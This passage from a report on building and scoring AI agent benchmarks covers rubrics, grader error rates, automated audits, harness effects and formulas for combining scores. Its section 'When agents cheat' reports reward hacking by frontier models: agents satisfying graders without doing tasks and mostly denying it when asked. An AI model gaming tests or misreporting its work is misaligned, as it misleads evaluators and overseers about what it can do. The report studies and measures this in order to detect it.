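Nuggets work less well for instructions, where the order of the steps matters. A rubric, which is a list of criteria, often with weights, can include a criterion for the order. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) uses rubrics to grade changes to software. A language model judges whether each criterion is met, and the criteria are weighted 1 if nice to have, 2 if important and 3 if necessary. A simple overall score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

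A rubric for the earlier Python question might give 3 points for activating the virtual environment before installing anything, 3 for installing the missing package, 2 for confirming the interpreter and 1 for checking which packages are present. An answer that includes all four steps but installs the package first would score 100% on nuggets that record only whether each step is present, and six points out of nine, or 67%, on the rubric. But a user who followed that answer would still have the error, so the builder may want to make the correct order a condition for any credit, which would reduce the score to zero.

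Steunebrink classifies rubric criteria along four axes: evaluation surface, verification mechanism, scoring semantics and criterion origin. For the criterion about order, the evaluation surface could be the written answer or the state of a computer after somebody has followed it. The verification mechanism could be a model's judgement or a program that runs the commands. Scoring semantics is whether the criterion is worth three points or is an absolute requirement. Criterion origin is the source of the criterion, such as an expert or a language model working from a reference answer. Recording all four for each criterion would help a reader see, for example, that a slice meant to test whether procedures work grades only how they read.

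A rubric needs testing as well. *FinProBench* (2026), which grades financial documents of the kind professionals produce, checks that every explicit requirement in the task has a criterion and that a grader can verify each criterion against a reference document. It also applies the rubric to documents known to differ in quality, to see whether the scores differ as they should. Finally, two evaluators score the same document independently. If they disagree, the rubric's wording may be too vague.

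Some qualities are hard to break into yes-or-no criteria. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) combines yes-or-no checks specific to each task with five broader criteria that former consultants score from 0 to 3. The broader criteria can catch a report that has all the right facts but is still poor advice. However, only one consultant graded each report, so a low score may reflect a strict consultant rather than a weak agent. Having two people grade even a fifth of the reports would show how much scores depend on the grader.

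### Checking what an agent did

When an agent changes something, the grader should check the result rather than rely on the agent's report. For a refund, it should check that the payment system shows one refund of the right amount to the right customer, and that other customers' records are unchanged. If several outcomes are acceptable, such as a refund to the card or to the customer's account, the grader must accept any of them.

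Tasks in which the agent should refuse a refund have the same problem as τ-bench, because an agent that does nothing leaves the records in the correct state and can pass. The grader can require the agent to tell the customer which rule applies. The builder can also report results on these tasks separately, which would show that an agent that never acts scores well on them and zero on the rest.

Claw-Eval grades its tasks against 2,159 criteria, about seven per task. Programs check objective matters, such as whether the agent called the right service or took a forbidden action, and a language model judges matters such as the quality of a reply. Ye and colleagues base both kinds of check on execution logs, the services' own records and copies of the final environment. They also store the evidence behind each verdict, so if an agent's developer disputes a grade, someone can look up what happened.

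### Measuring the errors of model graders

A language model can grade answers that a program can't, but it makes mistakes. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing its accuracy, its consistency when it grades the same answer twice, and its agreement with people. WebArena used a model grader without such a test, and the grader accepted empty answers on tasks with no valid answer.

The human labels need care too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) introduces a test set for model graders. Two groups of people, one hired and one internal, independently judged whether each output met each criterion. The researchers then settled disagreements by going back to the evidence. Without a second group, they could not have told a model's error from a labelling error.

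Overall agreement with people is a poor summary of a grader's accuracy. If 90% of an agent's answers are correct, a grader that passes everything will agree with people 90% of the time. A builder should measure two rates instead: how often the grader passes correct answers, and how often it passes wrong ones. Together they determine the score it will report:

reported score = true score × pass rate for correct answers + (1 − true score) × pass rate for wrong answers

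If a grader passes 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, an agent whose true score is 60% will get 61%, because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. An agent whose true score is 90% will get 86.5%. The grader therefore shrinks the difference between them from 30 points to 25.5, and a company that requires 90% for release would reject an agent that meets its standard.

If the two rates are known, the builder can estimate the true score by subtracting the pass rate for wrong answers from the reported score and dividing by the difference between the rates. With this grader, a reported 78% corresponds to (78 − 10) ÷ (95 − 10), or 80%. The correction is only as accurate as the rates. If people find that the grader passed 10 of 100 wrong answers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%. The rates can also differ between slices and between agents, for instance if the grader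 is more lenient with long and confident answers. The builder therefore needs labelled answers, including wrong ones, from every slice and from several agents.

Grader errors are easier to fix when they are sorted by cause. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) labels each criterion with the one to three skills a grader needs to judge it. If a model grader reliably finds required sentences but is poor at checking calculations, the builder could have a program check the calculations and keep the model for the rest.

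### Automated audits

Checking thousands of tasks by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use agents to do it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, in which a language model with access to a task's files looks for faults in the instructions, environment and grading. Across 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, it reported a major fault, one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

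The rate of major faults was 13.2% for mathematics, 17.1% for retrieval, 20.6% for agent and tool use, 41.5% for medicine and 42.2% for safety. In mathematics, where checking an answer is easy, most of the faults were in the instructions. In retrieval, the category closest to KARLBench, 57% of the faults were in the grading. The researchers attribute this to answers with many parts and to unreliable model graders.

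The auditor makes mistakes, so these percentages are not measured rates of faulty tasks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues compared its findings with faults that other people had found independently. On Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, it found 14 of 21 known faults, and 58% of its findings matched one of them. On two scientific benchmarks it found 15 of 24 and 10 of 12, but only 50% and 41% of its findings matched. Some of the unmatched findings may be real faults that nobody had listed. The researchers checked 11 findings on other Terminal-Bench tasks by hand and confirmed eight. The auditor is useful for deciding which tasks a person should check first, but a builder who deleted every task it flagged would lose many good ones.

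Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the order of the models. Scores would rise if the faults had been making agents fail, but they would also rise if the auditor had mistaken difficult tasks for faulty ones, so this result is weaker evidence than the comparison with known faults.

*AgentSuite* introduces COBA, a tool that audits tasks for mismatches between the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer and the scoring rules. For example, a request for a customer's latest order does not match an answer key written before that order was added to the database. COBA combines fixed rules with a language model's review, and *AgentSuite* reports that its results closely match those of expert reviewers.

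*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds programming tests at Meta. The system runs models of known relative strength on each candidate benchmark and repairs the benchmark until it passes a set of quality checks. To test these checks, the researchers ran them on five deliberately broken graders and one trivially easy benchmark, and all six failed. They describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient. A builder of a varied suite should be careful about expecting the stronger model to win every time. That expectation would have counted against KARLBench's report synthesis slice, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5.

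### When agents cheat

Agents sometimes satisfy a grader without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. This makes grading faults more serious, because a capable agent may find a weakness that no control submission covered. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five frontier models it tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks. Most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

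Cheating rates vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds rates from the same test of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

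A builder cannot subtract these percentages from a model's score on another suite, since the opportunities and incentives to cheat will differ. Instructions may also affect how often agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by other agents. But large differences in cheating rates between models are a problem for any comparison. If two agents both score 70%, and one of them cheated in 10% of its runs and passed each time, it did the task in only 60% of its runs.

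The builder should therefore check the logs for cheating, count runs that cheated as failures and publish the cheating rate beside the score. NIST encourages evaluators to use transcript analysis tools for this and to share their findings. In its own study of past evaluations, NIST reported only successful cases of cheating that its tool had flagged and people had confirmed. NIST acknowledges that the tool may have missed others, so such a count is best read as a minimum.

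## Fixing the harness, the tools and the budget

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, an abstract reasoning benchmark, in a harness that kept the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. It scored 62.7% in the standard harness used for other models, according to the software company MindStudio, presumably because it had to work out again what it had already concluded. An agent's score therefore depends on its model, its harness and its budget of time, steps, tokens and computing power.

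### What to fix or report

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe finding two scores for what was nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, about ten points apart. After an afternoon of reading they still could not tell which to cite. The two reports had used different harnesses, and the official one had changed in the meantime. A builder can spare readers this by fixing the following settings for every agent, or at least reporting them:

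| Setting | What to record | How it can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, reasoning effort, date of the run | A provider may put a new model behind an old name |
| Prompts | The full text | Instructions from the benchmark and the harness may conflict |
| Tools | Each tool, its version and any network access | An agent with web access may find the published answers |
| Context handling | What the harness keeps, cuts or summarises | The agent may lose a figure it has already found |
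| Limits | Steps, tokens, time and memory | A slow agent may fail tasks it could have solved |
| Retries and crashes | When the harness tries again and how a crash counts | A retry after a wrong answer is a second chance |
| Grader | Version of the tasks and of the grading code | A corrected grader gives different scores |
| Cost | Tokens and money spent | Two agents with equal scores may differ greatly in price |

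The way crashes are counted can change a score substantially. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs pass, 23 end in a wrong answer and 27 crash. The score is 50% if crashes count as failures and 68% if the builder leaves them out. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had to remove about 27% of their Terminal-Bench runs, which had been spoiled by problems such as provider outages and login errors, before they could analyse why agents failed.

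When two agents' scores are too close to separate, readers can choose between them by cost. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, the top two entries from May and June 2026 scored 83.1% and 83.8%, a difference within the margin of error. The entry that scored 83.1% cost $2,059 to run, and the one that scored 83.8% cost $553.

Few benchmark papers give all this information. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve of them from 0 to 1 on how fully they reported the identity of the benchmark, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the reasons for failure. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38 and the four older language-model papers averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the models or identified the exact software environment. One person did all the scoring, and some of the judgements are debatable. For example, the original SWE-bench paper got zero on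 the harness criterion even though it tested models without a harness.

### What KARLBench fixes

Databricks gave agents only vector search, so a low score points to poor searching or reasoning rather than trouble with a complicated set of tools. Some agents could do better in practice with more tools. A tool for reading the rest of a document would let them reach evidence beyond the 512-token cutoff in BrowseComp-Plus, but Databricks kept the cutoff so that its scores would remain comparable with published ones.

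Closed document collections make scores easier to compare and prevent agents from looking up the answers. When Liu and Han (2026) gave DeepSeek and Qwen models web access in early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the models fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts at programming tasks. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network.

Databricks also tried to return a similar amount of text per search on every slice by returning fewer passages where passages are long. But it set a maximum of twenty passages, so slices with short passages still get much less text. Multiplying the number of passages by their average length gives about 14,400 tokens per search on FinanceBench, 11,000 on FreshStack, 9,600 on BrowseComp-Plus, 6,200 on TREC-Biogen and 2,600 on QAMPARI. QAMPARI is the slice that requires complete lists, so a higher maximum might well raise its scores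 without any change to the model.

The search tool also varies between slices. Databricks used one embedding model for BrowseComp-Plus, another for PMBench and a third for the other four slices, to match either the public benchmark or its own product. Two agents on the same slice still face the same conditions, but comparisons between slices are less reliable because PMBench's low scores could partly reflect its embedding model.

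Databricks also trained its own model to summarise its history when that grows too long, and a rival in the same harness would not have had that practice. The effect could be large, since Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while models without that training varied far less.

### How much the harness and the budget matter

As part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which covers 21,730 rollouts, Kapoor and colleagues compared four models at lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Higher effort brought equal or lower accuracy in 21 of the 36. This is weak evidence that extra reasoning does harm, because the count includes ties and some of the benchmarks are small. On the 50-task airline benchmark, for instance, one task is worth two percentage points. But testers cannot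 assume that the highest setting will give a model's best accuracy.

The best harness also depended on the model. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Testing GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and testing Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, though their scores differed by about two points.

Buchanan and colleagues found larger effects on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They ran OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and in Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic one. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points lower. An earlier abstract by Buchanan, Linderman and Re gives the largest drop as 29.9 points.

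The gaps came mostly from the time limit, which more than half of all failed runs had hit. When the researchers extended the limit to as much as 32 times the original, the 20-point gap closed and the 30-point gap shrank to 5 points. Agents in Terminus-2 could solve most of the same tasks, but more slowly. Whether their slowness should count against them depends on the use, since a programmer waiting for a fix will care about speed but a company that runs its agents overnight may not.

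Memory limits have a similar effect. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic tested one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six levels of computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than when each task's stated limits were strictly enforced. Raising the limits to as much as three times the stated resources reduced crashes but did not change the score significantly, since most of the runs saved from crashing would have failed anyway. Beyond that, agents could solve tasks by methods that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages, which made the test easier.

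Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system stops the run, set close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. It also advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match. Terminal-Bench 4.0 follows Anthropic's method and sets a time limit of eight hours for every task, which the leading models rarely reach.

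Liu and Han's results point the other way. They ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and, unlike most earlier researchers, also reran the same model in the same harness. No harness was best across the models. On 45 hard programming tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the agent in the same harness. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were at most 5 points, allowing for uncertainty.

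There were exceptions. One harness, OpenCode, trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with a Qwen model but led one of them by 14 with a DeepSeek model. The Qwen deficit coincided with replies that were cut off at the output limit, which OpenCode does not continue. A harness may therefore matter little until an agent reaches a limit and then matter a great deal, which would reconcile the two studies. Before attributing a gain to a harness, testers should count the runs that hit each limit and compare the gain with the difference between two identical runs.

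### A common harness or each system's best

A common harness is the natural choice for comparing models, because every model gets the same prompts and tools. It suits a company that already has a harness and wants to know which model to put in it. But the harness may happen to favour one model, as Browser-Use and SeeAct did.

A harness can also hide what a model can do. The website of Princeton University's HAL leaderboard reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, in Anthropic's Claude Code than in the harness the researchers had been using. In Claude Code it scored 77.8%, or 95.5% after the researchers corrected grading errors by hand, and they declared the benchmark solved. The best score listed for the older harness is 51.1%, from the earlier Opus 4.1.

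Letting each system use its best harness shows what a customer would get, and is the better choice for measuring the most a model can do. But the result depends on how much work each developer put into the harness, including any tuning against the suite. Connecting a harness to a benchmark also takes work. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

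A suite can report results from two harnesses, as Buchanan and colleagues did by running models in Terminus-2 and, where available, in the maker's own harness. The time and resource limits still have to be the same. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) notes that official Terminal-Bench 2.0 submissions may use any harness but must run each task five times and may not change the time, memory, processor or storage limits. Terminal-Bench (2025) describes how the organisers enforced such rules by replacing an apparently leading score from OpenBlock Labs with a footnote, because the company had changed the time limits.

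Step limits are harder to equalise. If one harness lets an agent run ten commands per step and another allows only one, fifty steps is a much larger budget in the first. A limit on time or money is fairer when the harnesses differ.

### Errors that produce believable scores

Even with every setting fixed, the software that runs the grader can fail without anyone noticing. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recalculated results from HAL and τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, using only their published records, and found four errors that had not produced an error message or an implausible number.

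The largest concerned HAL's airline results. HAL had tested nine models in two harnesses, one written for the benchmark and a general-purpose one called Generalist. On the 41 tasks that involve the booking database, Generalist scored 13 points lower. This seemed consistent with two other HAL benchmarks, where specialised harnesses had usually scored higher, and a reader could have concluded that general-purpose harnesses are less accurate.

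The grader often did not run on Generalist's conversations. It starts only when the agent transfers the customer to a person or the simulated customer ends the conversation. Generalist usually finished its work, sent a closing message and stopped. The simulated customer rarely replied in the way that ends a conversation, so the system stored a score of zero. The grader ran on 98% of the specialised harness's conversations but only 51% of Generalist's.

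Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied the benchmark's own rule to the ungraded runs. Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, so some of it may reflect agents passing by doing nothing. But the score also rose on tasks that require a change, from 28% to 33%, and in 23 ungraded conversations the agent had made exactly the change required. Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models, mostly by less than before. Liu proposes printing the share of runs that reached the grader beside every score. This would have alerted readers to the problem by showing that only 51% of Generalist's runs were graded.

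HAL's costs were also wrong. Its logging software recorded some model calls twice, once in an outer layer and once in an inner one, and HAL added both. The reported usage was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run listed at $149.98 actually cost $74.99. Because only some costs were doubled, comparisons between runs were unreliable too. If only one of the two web agents listed at $171 and $1,577 was affected, the true ratio of their costs could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 instead of 9. Liu recommends counting only the outer calls and printing the ratio of the combined total to the outer total, since a ratio of exactly two would reveal the double counting.

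The third error was that the logs mixed the grader's actions with the agent's. To find out what the database should look like, the airline grader carries out the correct actions in the same environment the agent used, and the environment adds them to the same list. Liu found the grader's actions among the agent's in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed a perfect solution. A model trained on these records would be trained partly on the answer key. The remedy is to label every action with whoever took it.

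The last error arose when testers applied a new version of the τ²-bench grader to old runs. The program failed to recognise the format of four files and rebuilt their environments without the tools that the simulated user needed. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points. Correct changes can also alter rankings, as when an announced fix to the banking tasks moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Liu therefore asks leaderboard operators to state which version of the tasks and grader produced each score, and to publish the scores before and after any regrading. He also suggests putting a list of known errors inside each archive of logs, because people who have already downloaded it will not see a correction on a website.

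HAL's maintainers confirmed the three errors in their data within five weeks and added warnings, but the numbers were still unchanged in early November 2026. Liu reasonably expects similar errors elsewhere because other benchmarks share the same design, though he examined only two leaderboards. Anyone running KARLBench could apply his first check by counting the runs that end without an answer. Fifteen such runs in the finance slice would lower its score by up to ten points.

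### Reading the logs

Logs can also explain scores that the system calculated correctly. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a log should include all of the agent's inputs, steps and outputs, and what the grader saw and decided. Without the agent's full instructions, for example, a reader can't tell whether an unusual shortcut broke the rules.

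HAL's logs showed several problems that were not visible in the scores. One airline harness included real benchmark tasks among the examples in its prompt, and the researchers dropped its results. On AssistantBench, a web research test, agents received conflicting instructions for when they could not find an answer. The benchmark's instructions were to leave the answer blank, but the harness's were to give an answer and mark it as failed. Some agents lost credit by explaining why they had no answer. Across three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. They might have failed those tasks anyway, but an engineer should fix the obstacles before trying to improve the model.

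Two failures with the same score can also have very different consequences. An agent that declines to book a flight and one that charges the wrong credit card both get zero. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to decide what they are looking for before they start. For a rare disaster such as a deleted database, a few confirmed cases are enough to establish the danger, and people can check each one by hand. The search should therefore be broad, since false alarms do little harm and a missed case could do a great deal.

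### Comparison tables at model launches

When companies launch a model, they rarely test every rival under the same conditions. Google DeepMind says in its notes on Gemini 3 Deep Think that other companies' scores are self-reported unless otherwise noted. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes using the better of a rival's self-reported score and the score Meta measured for that rival, with some exceptions for coding and agent tests. This is generous to rivals, but it puts results from different setups in the same table.

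Four companies released major models within about a week at the start of September 2026. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared their tables and found scores copied from one to the next. Where companies had not copied, they sometimes disagreed widely about the same model:

| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic's table | Google's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 75.4% | 68.3% |
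| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | – | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | – | 46.7% |

Google took its figure from Anthropic's announcement, so the agreement between them doesn't confirm the score. On AutomationBench, Opus 5 leads in both Anthropic's and Meta's tables, but both models score far higher in Meta's. Taking one model's score from Anthropic's table and the other's from Meta's could put either model ahead by more than 19 points.

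Small leads are especially unreliable in such tables. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Meta reported 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, OpenAI 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and Google 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Tenten reports that the benchmark has 113 tasks, so the highest and lowest of these scores differ by about two tasks. Meta ran its own model but took its rivals' scores from a public leaderboard.

Marie does not object to reusing a published score if the source is clear and the test was the same. The risk is that a company tunes the setup for its new model and compares the result with older or less favourable runs of its rivals. At launch, OpenAI compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its predecessor's 7.8% (The Next Web, 2026). If the predecessor ran in the standard harness, the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. That would still be an enormous improvement, but about 37 points of Astra's published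 score would be due to the harness.

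## Combining the slice scores into one number

Once every agent has run under the same conditions, the builder has a score for each agent on each slice, and usually combines them into a total. The choice of formula can decide which agent comes first. On KARLBench, GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four slices and trails on two:

| Slice | Questions used | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5's lead |
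|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 230 | 68.3 | 54.6 | +13.7 |
| TREC-Biogen | 65 | 68.2 | 75.2 | −7.0 |
| FreshStack | 203 | 55.6 | 55.0 | +0.6 |
| FinanceBench | 150 | 86.7 | 79.3 | +7.4 |
| QAMPARI | 1,000 | 44.4 | 54.8 | −10.4 |
| PMBench | 57 | 37.5 | 32.6 | +4.9 |

### Seven formulas

In the formulas below, s is an agent's score on a slice, n is the number of slices, q is the number of questions in a slice, w is the weight the builder gives that slice (the weights add up to 1), and b is a baseline agent's score on that slice. *KARL* reports only the macro-average. The other totals were calculated for this report from *KARL*'s slice scores and question counts.

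| Rule | Formula | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-average | (s₁ + … + sₙ) ÷ n | 60.1 | 58.6 |
| Micro-average | (q₁s₁ + … + qₙsₙ) ÷ (q₁ + … + qₙ) | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Weighted mean (QAMPARI 30%, others 14% each) | w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ | 57.6 | 58.0 |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) | 57.8 | 56.3 |
| Baseline-relative mean | average of (s − b) ÷ b | +14.9% | +11.0% |
| Mean win rate | comparisons won ÷ comparisons made | 62.0% | 47.2% |
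| Minimum | the lowest s | 37.5 | 32.6 |

The baseline is GLM 4.5 Air, which Databricks later trained. The win rate compares each model with the nine other untrained models on each of the six slices, for a total of 54 comparisons, and counts a tie as half a win.

Sonnet 4.5 wins the micro-average because QAMPARI supplies 59% of the questions. A micro-average is reasonable when the number of questions reflects how often users ask for each kind of work, but KARLBench's question counts mostly reflect the sizes of the public tests. Databricks also scored only 230 of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, for reasons unrelated to users. If it had scored all 830 and the percentages had stayed the same, GPT-5 would have won by 57.2 to 56.4.

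The macro-average gives every slice equal weight regardless of size, so each question in a small slice counts more than one in a large slice. Getting one more PMBench question completely right adds 0.29 points to the total, while one more QAMPARI question adds 0.017. A builder who knows what the agent will be used for can instead weight each slice by its share of requests or by how serious a mistake would be. If the other five slices share the remaining weight equally, Sonnet 4.5 overtakes GPT-5 once QAMPARI's weight exceeds about 27%. A company that mostly needs complete lists, which QAMPARI tests, should therefore prefer Sonnet 4.5 even though its macro-average is lower.

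Equal weights also do not give the slices equal influence on the ranking. Scores for the ten untrained models span 31 points on BrowseComp-Plus and only 13.5 on PMBench, so BrowseComp-Plus can shift a model's average much more. GPT-5's 13.7-point lead on BrowseComp-Plus is larger than its net lead summed over all six slices, which is 9.2 points.

The two kinds of average can also agree closely. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, average over the 260 tasks of WorkBuddyBench, which has four domains of 50 to 80 tasks each. Their memory system raised this micro-average from 69.9 to 71.6, and the macro-average also rises by 1.7 points. Neither average shows that scores fell slightly on coding and office work while rising on security and web tasks.

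### How far strength can offset weakness

Suppose one agent scores 60 on each slice of a two-slice suite and another scores 90 and 30. Both have a macro-average of 60, because a point gained on one slice offsets a point lost on the other. The second agent scores lower on the geometric mean (52 versus 60) and on the minimum (30 versus 60).

With a geometric mean, the same percentage gain on any slice raises the total by the same proportion. For GPT-5, one more point on PMBench raises the total as much as 2.3 more points on FinanceBench, because its PMBench score is much lower. This suits a company that needs an agent to be competent at everything. But a zero on any slice makes the total zero, even if a faulty grader caused it.

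If the combined score is the minimum of the slice scores, a high score on one slice can't make up for a low score on another. This is appropriate when a failure in any slice would make the agent unusable, but it discards most of the data. All ten untrained models score lowest on PMBench, so ranking them by their minimum means ranking them on its 57 questions alone. Sonnet 4.5 would fall from fifth place to last, below GLM 4.5 Air, which it beats on every other slice. Slices differ in difficulty, so setting a separate required score for each slice makes more sense for release decisions.

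### Baselines and units

A baseline-relative mean is useful when the slices have different units. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) uses one to score agents that build seven machine-learning models. Higher is better for some measures, such as classification accuracy, and lower is better for others, such as forecasting error. Each task's score is the agent's improvement on a simple starting program, as a fraction of that program's score, and the overall score is the average of the seven fractions.

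Averaging relative improvements over the baseline gives the most influence to tasks with a weak baseline. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, an average improvement of 30.2%. Its image classification accuracy was 69.0%, against a baseline of 34.3%, which is an improvement of 101%. That task accounts for 48% of the overall score, while time-series forecasting, where the baseline was already close to published results, accounts for 1%.

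The combined score also depends on whether the builder measures gains in accuracy or reductions in errors. Opus 4.7 raised accuracy on text classification from 79.3% to 92.1%, which is a 16% gain in accuracy but a 62% cut in errors. On image classification, it doubled accuracy and cut errors by 53%. Using error reductions would therefore make text classification count for more than image classification instead of much less. Scoring all three accuracy tasks this way would move GPT-5.5 from third place to second, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

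### When a few tasks carry most of the score

The harmonic mean, which benchmark builders sometimes use for speeds and ratios, penalises low values even more heavily than the geometric mean. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks in which agents make existing software run faster, uses it to combine speed ratios. The ratio for a task is the agent's speedup divided by the speedup that an expert achieved, so 1 means that the agent matched the expert. With N tasks, the score is:

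score = N ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ ratio over all tasks)

The benchmark treats any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001. A task where the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum of reciprocals, and a task where it doubles the expert's speedup adds 0.5, so beating the expert on a task can never lower the sum by more than 1. A task at the lower limit adds 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and hit the limit on one would score 0.33 instead of 1. Ratios this low can occur when the agent's change is incorrect, because the benchmark treats it as no change and the expert may have made the program hundreds of times faster.

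Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, calculated each task's share of this sum for eight agents. The worst ten tasks, 2% of the benchmark, accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum, and for Claude Opus 4.5 a single task accounted for a third.

Raising the lower limit from 0.001 to 0.5 changed the rank of six of the eight agents. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first, swapping places with Opus 4.5. Chen and colleagues do not argue that 0.5 is the right limit or that severe failures should go unpunished, and a user who cannot tolerate such failures may want a harsh penalty. But a reader who saw only the official ranking would not know how heavily it depended on a few tasks.

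The researchers also compared SWE-fficiency with GSO, a similar benchmark that gives full credit for a task if the agent matches the expert and no credit otherwise. The two official rankings disagreed on the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of agents. When they applied GSO's rule to SWE-fficiency's results, the disagreements fell to 6. So the scoring rule explains part of the difference, and the tasks and the agents' work on them explain the rest.

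### Ranking rules and Arrow's theorem

A builder can avoid the problem of units by using only each model's rank on each slice. This creates a different problem, which social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, has examined for decades. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. They then restate a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule that uses only ranks can meet all of these conditions:

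- No single task always decides the overall order.
- If every task puts model A above model B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order those two models, and not on which other models are in the table.
- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.

The mean win rate breaks the third condition in KARLBench's own results. Among the ten untrained models, Qwen 3.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each win 17 of their 54 comparisons. Leaving out GLM 4.5 Air puts Qwen ahead by 13 wins to 12, while leaving out GPT-5.2 instead puts Haiku ahead by 14 to 13, even though their own scores stay the same. On the macro-average, Qwen leads by 55.5 to 53.9 whichever other models are in the table.

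Larger leaderboards have the same weakness. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranks models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by accuracy, speed and length of answer. On high school world history, Claude 3 Opus fell from above GPT-3.5 to below it when the researchers added an old Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all fifteen models already in the table. Llama 2 was faster than Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so only Opus lost a place on speed. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

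Another option is to compare the models two at a time and prefer the one that wins on most measures. This meets the third condition, but it may not produce a ranking. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Each model loses to one of the others, so none can come first. Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of three measures and found such cycles in 51 subjects.

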